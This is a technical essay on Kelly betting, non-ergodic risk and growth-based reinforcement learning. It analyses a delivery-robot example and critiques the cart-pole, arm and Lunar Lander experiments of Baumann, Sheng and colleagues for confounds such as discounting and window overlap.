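The number of bets needed therefore depends on the edge relative to the volatility. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that a moderate number can be enough when risk is low, but a small edge can require many more. Thorp considers an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning, roughly the situation of a skilled blackjack player. After 10,000 bets, the Kelly bettor has only about a 69% chance of being ahead of the half-Kelly bettor. She needs 160,000 bets for a 98% chance. If they play at separate tables with independent results, she needs five times as many bets for the same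 chance.

It can also take a long time just to be confident of making a profit. Thorp finds that an investor whose wealth grows at 10% a year at the full Kelly fraction needs 80 years for a 98% chance of being above her starting point. With half Kelly, she needs about 36 years. (Thorp gives 26.7, which leaves out the slower growth at half Kelly.) By the formula above, full Kelly would need 320 years for a 98% chance of beating half Kelly. Half Kelly can therefore make a profit likely within a working lifetime, long before the extra growth of full Kelly becomes reliable.

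### The delivery robot

Fractional Kelly betting works because a bettor can reduce her stake, but many fatal risks are all or nothing. Baumann and colleagues open their tutorial with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus 1 point for each time step it takes. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, and on each trip there is a 1% risk that someone in the crowd will destroy the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe one earns 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually. Baumann and colleagues call this a variation on Russian roulette, a classic illustration of non-ergodicity.

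The example shows that an average per trip can mislead, but it doesn't show that expected return does. If a fatal trip pays nothing, the expected total from n trips on the direct route is

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^n) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99^n),

compared with 80n on the safe route. After 22 trips, the direct route is still ahead, by 1,767 to 1,760. After 23 trips, the safe route is ahead, by 1,840 to 1,839, and its lead keeps growing because the direct route's total can never exceed 8,910.

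An agent that maximises expected total reward does better than one that always takes the same route. The direct route raises the expected reward of the current trip by 9.1 points but carries a 1% chance of losing all later rewards, so it is worth taking only if those rewards total less than 910 points. The agent therefore takes the safe route until the last 11 trips, then switches to the direct route. With no fixed end and a typical discount factor of 0.99 per trip, it always takes the safe route. It would take the direct route only if the discount factor were below about 0.92.

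The direct route is also twice as fast, which doesn't show up when counting by trips. If the robot can start a new delivery as soon as it finishes the last one, the direct route earns 9 points per step while the robot survives, and the safe route earns 4. In that case, the safe route takes the lead only after 1,900 steps, enough for 95 safe deliveries.

Maximising expected return works well for this robot because its rewards don't compound. Survivors earn at most 90 points a trip, which cannot make up for a growing number of destroyed robots. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, and her wealth doubles each time she survives. Her expected wealth, counting death as zero, rises by two thirds a round. After ten rounds it is 165 times her starting wealth, but she has only a 16% chance of being alive. An agent maximising expected wealth would keep playing, whereas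 one maximising growth would refuse to start.

### Why a small fatal risk can tie with a large one

An agent can refuse a risk of destruction only if it has a safe alternative. Suppose the delivery robot has no safe route and must choose between two that each give 90 points per delivery. The chance of destruction on each trip is 1% on the first route and one in a million on the second. The robot completes an average of 99 deliveries on the first route and almost a million on the second. But the time average of its rewards is 0 on both routes, as it is under any constant risk of destruction and for a robot that never leaves the depot.

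The logarithm leads to a similar tie if destruction wipes out everything the agent owns. Any positive probability of ending with zero makes the expected logarithm of wealth minus infinity. A growth-maximiser would therefore turn down any gain, however large, to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of total loss. But if every option carries some risk of total loss, they all score minus infinity, and the agent has no reason to prefer a one-in-a-million risk to a 1% risk.

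In betting, the infinite penalty for ruin is useful because it makes the agent hold back some of its money. A robot moving through a crowd doesn't have this option, because it can't put only part of itself at risk.

If the owner keeps the points the robot earned before it was destroyed, the logarithm fails in a different way. The safe route's total rises by a fixed amount per trip, so its logarithmic growth rate is 0. The direct route's rate is also 0, because its total stops rising. Since the dynamics are additive, the appropriate growth rate is points per trip, which favours the safe route but again ties the two dangerous routes.

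Researchers in automated planning ran into the same difficulty from another direction. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, study agents that must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost but may enter a dead end, a state from which the goal is out of reach. If dead ends are unavoidable and cost infinitely much, every policy has an infinite expected cost. Their example is an expedition up Mount Everest, where no plan removes the risk of death. They propose two remedies:

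- The agent first maximises the probability of reaching the goal, then picks the cheapest of the policies that achieve this maximum.
- The designer sets a finite penalty D for failure, and the agent minimises expected cost including the penalty.

They prove that the two remedies give the same policies once the penalty D is above some threshold. In one of their examples, an action that costs 1 reaches the goal half the time, while another costs 3 and always succeeds. The two have equal expected costs at D = 4, and the reliable action is better for any larger D. They know of no principled way to choose D in general, but D = 500 gave policies that were optimal by both standards on all their test problems. Solving the problems with a finite penalty was also at least ten times as fast.

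Putting survival first doesn't carry over directly to a robot that works for ever, because any constant risk makes its chance of surviving for ever zero. Over a fixed number of trips, this rule does separate the two dangerous routes, but it would also give up almost all the robot's earnings for a tiny reduction in risk. A finite penalty for dying avoids this. In the original choice between 90 points with a 1% risk and 80 points safely, the two routes tie on a single trip when the penalty is 910 points. The agent with a fixed number of trips also switches routes when its future rewards are worth 910 points. For an agent that maximises its expected total, the rewards it would lose by dying already act as a penalty.

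Estimation error is worse for fatal risks than for bets, because an agent cannot learn from its own destruction. A robot that has survived 100 trips through a crowd might still face a 1% risk of destruction on each trip, since 37% of robots facing that risk would survive that long. To be 95% confident that the risk per trip is below one in a million, its operator would need about three million trips without a loss, presumably by many robots.

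### Floors and finite horizons

If a failure leaves the agent with some wealth, the penalty becomes finite and the tie disappears. Suppose a venture increases wealth by 5% each round but occasionally fails, leaving only a small share of it. The table shows the growth rate per round for two failure probabilities.

| Share of wealth left after a failure | 1% chance of failure | One-in-a-million chance |
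|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.2% | +4.9% |
| 0.1% | −2.1% | +4.9% |
| 0.0001% | −9.0% | +4.9% |
| 0 | Minus infinity | Minus infinity |

With any floor above zero, the smaller risk is better. Whether the 1% risk is acceptable depends on the floor. If the floor is real, such as insurance or savings that the agent cannot touch, the dynamics determine whether the risk is acceptable. If the designer adds a small number inside the logarithm only to avoid a code error, that number determines how much risk the agent takes, even though the agent can still lose everything.

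A wealth floor that someone else pays for can encourage recklessness. If the operator tops up a coin-toss agent to 1 whenever its wealth falls below that, an agent holding exactly 1 loses nothing on tails, so its best choice in that round is to stake everything.

Even if the task ends after a fixed number of rounds, expected log wealth is still minus infinity whenever a single round carries any risk of total loss. The average reward, however, then depends on the size of the risk. Over 1,000 trips, the robot earns an expected 8.9 points a trip on the route with a 1% risk, 80 on the safe route and almost 90 on the route with a one-in-a-million risk.

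Over an infinite run, the time-average reward is 80 for the safe route and 0 for the one-in-a-million route. But the safe route's expected total reward overtakes the other's only after about 240,000 trips, which would take 66 years at ten deliveries a day.

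## Do agents trained this way prove more robust in tests?

A robust agent keeps working when conditions differ from those it trained under. Growth-based training has succeeded in the coin-toss game, but robustness matters most for machines, so its developers have also tested it on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, moving a two-link arm to a target and landing a small spacecraft. They report gains on all three, but none of these tasks has compounding rewards, and other features of the training could explain much of the improvement.

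### The pole and the arm

Baumann and colleagues compared ergodic REINFORCE, which fits a new transformation after every episode, with standard REINFORCE. They ran each algorithm five times per task and altered the machine for the test.

| | Cart-pole | Reaching arm |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 episodes of up to 100 steps | 500 episodes of up to 200 steps |
| Test | 100 episodes of up to 200 steps | 100 episodes of up to 200 steps |
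| Altered part | Pole length, from 0.5 to 1 | One link, from 1 to 1.5 |
| Ergodic REINFORCE | Close to the maximum return of 200 | Still worked on the altered arm |
| Standard REINFORCE | Lower | Close to the lowest possible return |

The paper is inconsistent about the size of the cart-pole gain. It describes the gain as "slight" in a figure caption but reports in the main text that the standard algorithm performed significantly worse. The gain on the arm was clearly large.

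Five runs of each algorithm are enough to detect a large difference. Chance alone would make all five runs of one algorithm beat all five of the other only once in 252 times. A slight difference is harder to detect. If returns typically varied by 40 points between training runs, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 25 points.

The design also makes it hard to separate robustness from ordinary skill. An agent that had learned to balance better would score higher on any pole. On the arm, ergodic REINFORCE already had the higher return during training. A robust agent's score should fall less when the machine changes, and measuring that drop requires tests on both the original and altered machines. The cart-pole test also doubled the length of the episode, so a poor score could come from either change.

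A longer pole falls more slowly, which gives the agent more time to react. In the standard simulation, a small tilt doubles in about 9 steps with the original pole and about 12 with the longer one. A policy tuned to the original pole may still push at the wrong moments. Poles shorter than the original would have been a harder test of the agent's reactions.

### What the algorithm optimises on cart-pole

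Cart-pole gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays balanced, so the learned transformation leaves its rewards unchanged. There is also no trade-off between the average run and the typical one, since a policy that never drops the pole is best for both. If ergodic REINFORCE does better here, it must be learning the same goal more effectively.

One possible reason is discounting. Baumann and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.99 for both tasks. If their code transforms the discounted return, then after k steps that return is

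R = 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99^(k−1) = 100(1 − 0.99^k),

and the next step adds 0.99^k, which equals 1 − 0.01R. The steps shrink as the return grows, so the learned function becomes steeper to compensate:

h(R) = ∫ du/(1 − 0.01u) = −100 ln(1 − 0.01R) = 1.005k.

The transformed return rises by the same amount at every step, so the transformation cancels the discount. Standard REINFORCE gives the hundredth step 37% of the weight of the first, while the ergodic version would weight them equally. On this reading, ergodic REINFORCE is ordinary REINFORCE with a discount factor of 1, which plausibly helps an agent that has to balance for 200 steps. Running the standard algorithm without discounting would be an easy way to test this. Baumann and colleagues suggest that growth objectives might one day make the discount factor unnecessary, but a designer can already set it to 1 in a task with a fixed maximum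 length.

Scale is another possible source. If the code averaged the transformed changes over the steps actually played, every cart-pole episode would get the same score and the agents couldn't learn. They did learn, so the code probably adds the changes up or divides their sum by a fixed number. Dividing by 100, for example, would make each plain gradient step 100 times smaller, as a lower learning rate would. Baumann and colleagues list one learning rate per task, so it may have suited one of the two algorithms better.

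### Why the arm's reward matters

The description of the arm experiment doesn't give the reward formula, which matters a great deal. For small steps, a transformed reward is roughly the original reward divided by its typical size at that level of return. Suppose the arm's reward is minus its distance from the target. An arm stuck 2 units away receives −2 at every step, and an arm resting 0.01 units away receives −0.01. Because ergodic REINFORCE fits a new transformation after each episode, both arms end up with a transformed reward of −1 per step, so the algorithm could not distinguish the good episode from the bad one.

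Since the agents did learn, either the code keeps part of the transformation fixed between episodes or the task has a different reward. The task may be Acrobot, a two-link arm that loses 1 point per step until it reaches its target. Acrobot is in Gym, the collection of test environments that Baumann and colleagues used. Its links have length 1 and its actions are discrete, which fits Baumann and colleagues' description better than Gym's reacher, whose links are much shorter and whose actions are continuous. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022) had also tested algorithms on cart-pole and Acrobot in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, and Noorani is a co-author of the ergodicity paper. However, Baumann and colleagues write that their tuning experiment used the same reacher benchmark as an earlier paper, so this identification is uncertain.

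If the arm does lose 1 point per step, the transformation again only cancels the discount. That would fit the results, because discounting removes more of the difference between good and bad episodes on the arm than on the cart. The table compares episodes that end three quarters of the way through with episodes that run to the limit.

| Task | Returns without discounting | Difference | Returns with a factor of 0.99 | Difference |
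|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, 75 or 100 steps | 75 or 100 | 25% | 52.9 or 63.4 | 17% |
| Arm, 150 or 200 steps | −150 or −200 | 25% | −77.9 or −86.6 | 10% |

Percentages are relative to the full-length episode. Under discounting, an arm gets little credit for reaching its target late, so cancelling the discount should help more in that case, though this explanation is a conjecture. Baumann and colleagues say their released code covers the transformation and the coin toss, so the control experiments remain unchecked.

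### Using the transformation to tune other agents

In an appendix, Baumann and colleagues used the transformation to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. They compared it with BOIL (Bayesian optimization for iterative learning), which Nguyen, Schulze and Osborne published in 2020. BOIL compresses a learning curve into one score, giving little weight to early episodes and more to later ones, so that steady high performance scores higher than a brief spike. It then uses the scores to decide which settings to try next.

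Baumann and colleagues kept BOIL's code and replaced its S-shaped weighting with their learned transformation. They tuned the learning rates and discount factor of the standard algorithms double deep Q-networks, on cart-pole, and advantage actor-critic, on the reacher. Over five training runs, their version did about as well as BOIL on cart-pole and better on the reacher.

The result suggests that the transformation is useful for summarising noisy learning curves. It doesn't show whether growth is a better goal, because the agents trained on ordinary rewards and the transformation was applied to the sequence of episode returns. The experiment also didn't alter the machines. Baumann and colleagues tried BOIL on the coin toss too, where the two aims do conflict, but the enormous returns in some runs caused numerical problems.

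### The weighted objective on Lunar Lander

Sheng and Baumann compared their mixture of expected return and estimated growth with ordinary multi-step Q-learning. In Lunar Lander, where the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it safely, their method with windows of N = 2 steps beat the baseline for every nonzero λ they tried. On cart-pole, with N = 5, it beat the baseline for most values of λ. They plotted the total rewards from 100 episodes and report that both the median and the mean improved, but they don't give the size of the gain in the text.

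They also do not state how many agents they trained for each λ. A hundred episodes show how much one agent's results vary, but another agent trained with the same settings might have learned a quite different policy. None of the experiments altered the machine, so they measure performance on the training task rather than robustness to change.

The Lunar Lander comparison has a more specific flaw. On this task, the baseline uses overlapping windows and Sheng and Baumann's method does not, although they write that only λ varies between the two. An agent with overlapping windows learns from steps 1 and 2, then from steps 2 and 3. An agent without overlap learns from steps 1 and 2, then from steps 3 and 4, so after the same number of updates it has seen about twice as much of the game.

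Any benefit from the growth term should fade as λ approaches zero, while a benefit from the windows should remain at every λ. The windows alone would explain an improvement at every nonzero λ, but the growth term could also explain it if Sheng and Baumann tested no very small values. A baseline with λ = 0 and no overlap would separate the two effects.

The size of the rewards matters too. The standard game gives 100 points for landing and deducts 100 for crashing. If γ is 0.99 and λ is ½, a crash contributes about −50 to the learning signal through the ordinary rewards and only −0.1 through the growth estimate, so the main effect at this weight is again to shrink the rewards.

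When λ is close to 1, the growth estimate matters more, but it makes the penalty for crashing smaller relative to the penalty for using fuel. The square root shrinks a crash from −100 to −10. Firing the main engine loses 0.3 points per step, or 0.6 over two steps, which the root turns into about −0.77. A crash is therefore equivalent to 333 steps of engine use under the original rewards, but only 26 under the estimate, ignoring the game's other rewards. An agent trained on the estimate alone has less reason to use fuel to avoid a crash.

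### The weighted objective on cart-pole

In Sheng and Baumann's cart-pole task, the agent receives +1 for each step it keeps the pole balanced and −1 when the pole falls. They consider these rewards relatively ergodic, which makes the task a weak test of a method designed for non-ergodic rewards. At λ = ½ and γ = 0.99, the ordinary rewards contribute 2.45 over five balanced steps, while the growth estimate contributes 0.03.

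The agent stored its values in a table, using a finite set of states for the cart's positions, speeds and angles. If all values start at zero, halving every reward halves every value and leaves every choice unchanged. At moderate λ, the only difference from the baseline that can affect the agent's choices is then the growth term, which is about 1% of the signal. Chance differences between training runs may explain more of the reported gain than that term does. Training 20 or more agents at each λ would show whether the improvement is real.

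### Missing comparisons

Neither group compared its agents with risk-sensitive ones on these tasks. This is a serious gap, because a transformation can speed up learning for reasons that have nothing to do with growth. Noorani and colleagues' risk-sensitive REINFORCE weights each action by (1/β) exp(βR), where R is the discounted reward that follows the action. Expanding the exponential gives

1/β + R + ½βR² + …

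The constant 1/β acts as a baseline, a number that an algorithm subtracts from the return to reduce noise without changing the goal. Terms that contain R² or higher powers do change the goal, although Noorani and colleagues count every term other than R as a baseline. With β = −0.01, returns of 150 and 200 receive weights of −22.3 and −13.5. These weights differ by 65% in size, compared with 33% for the raw returns, so the better episode is easier to distinguish from the noise. Noorani and colleagues report much lower variance and faster learning.

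They also offer a precise definition of robustness. A policy is robust if its return exceeds a level ξ with at least a chosen probability in every altered system that is close enough to the original. For a risk-averse exponential policy, the chance of a return at or below ξ is at most

(R_max − U + D/|β|)/(R_max − ξ),

where R_max is the highest possible return, U is the policy's exponential utility in training and D is the relative entropy between the altered system and the original. With R_max = 200, U = 190 and D/|β| = 5, at most 15% of cart-pole episodes would end with 100 points or fewer.

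Even this guarantee doesn't cover the tests with a longer pole. In the standard simulation, the cart and pole move without random disturbances, so a longer pole produces movements that have zero probability with the original one, which makes D infinite. Only experiments can show whether any of these methods, risk-sensitive or growth-based, still works when the pole's length changes.

Research on robust control has used stronger test designs. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained several agents on a pole of length 0.75 and tested them over 200 episodes on poles of various lengths, including the original. A robust deep Q-network coped with other lengths but was overly cautious on the original pole. A Bayesian variant did best on both the original pole and longer ones. Growth-trained agents need this kind of comparison, because testing them only on an altered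 machine can't show whether caution hurts their performance on the original.

### Failure rates and a measure of non-ergodicity

Mean returns can also hide the failures that growth-based training is supposed to prevent. An agent that balances for 200 steps in 95% of episodes and falls after 20 in the rest has a mean of 191. So does an agent that always falls after 191 steps. The average over the worst 5% of episodes is 20 for the first agent and 191 for the second. Noorani and colleagues report this kind of tail average and the variance alongside the mean. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) reports the reward and also counts how often the pole fell or the cart left the track across 500 trials.

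As with the delivery robot, measuring rare failures takes many more tests than these studies ran. Even if an agent completed 100 episodes without failing, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

It would also help to know which benchmarks are non-ergodic, but Baumann and colleagues' March 2026 tutorial lists a principled measure of this as an open problem. One could run a fixed policy many times and check whether the time averages of different runs converge to the same value. This would detect a hidden choice at the start, such as whether a coin is fair or two-headed. But it would miss the non-ergodicity of the coin toss at full stake, where practically every simulated run shrinks to nothing, so the time averages agree.

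Plotting the size of rewards against the return so far, as is done when learning the transformation, would reveal that case but not the hidden coin. A useful measure would probably need separate scores for several kinds of non-ergodicity.

According to the tutorial, researchers have tried all three training methods only in relatively simple environments. The learned transformation and the weighted objective were tested on control tasks, while the published tests of repeated-round training used betting games. There appears to have been no replication or larger test since March. Most importantly, nobody has compared these methods in a complex environment where rewards compound and the agent can choose how much to risk, such as a market where it can borrow.
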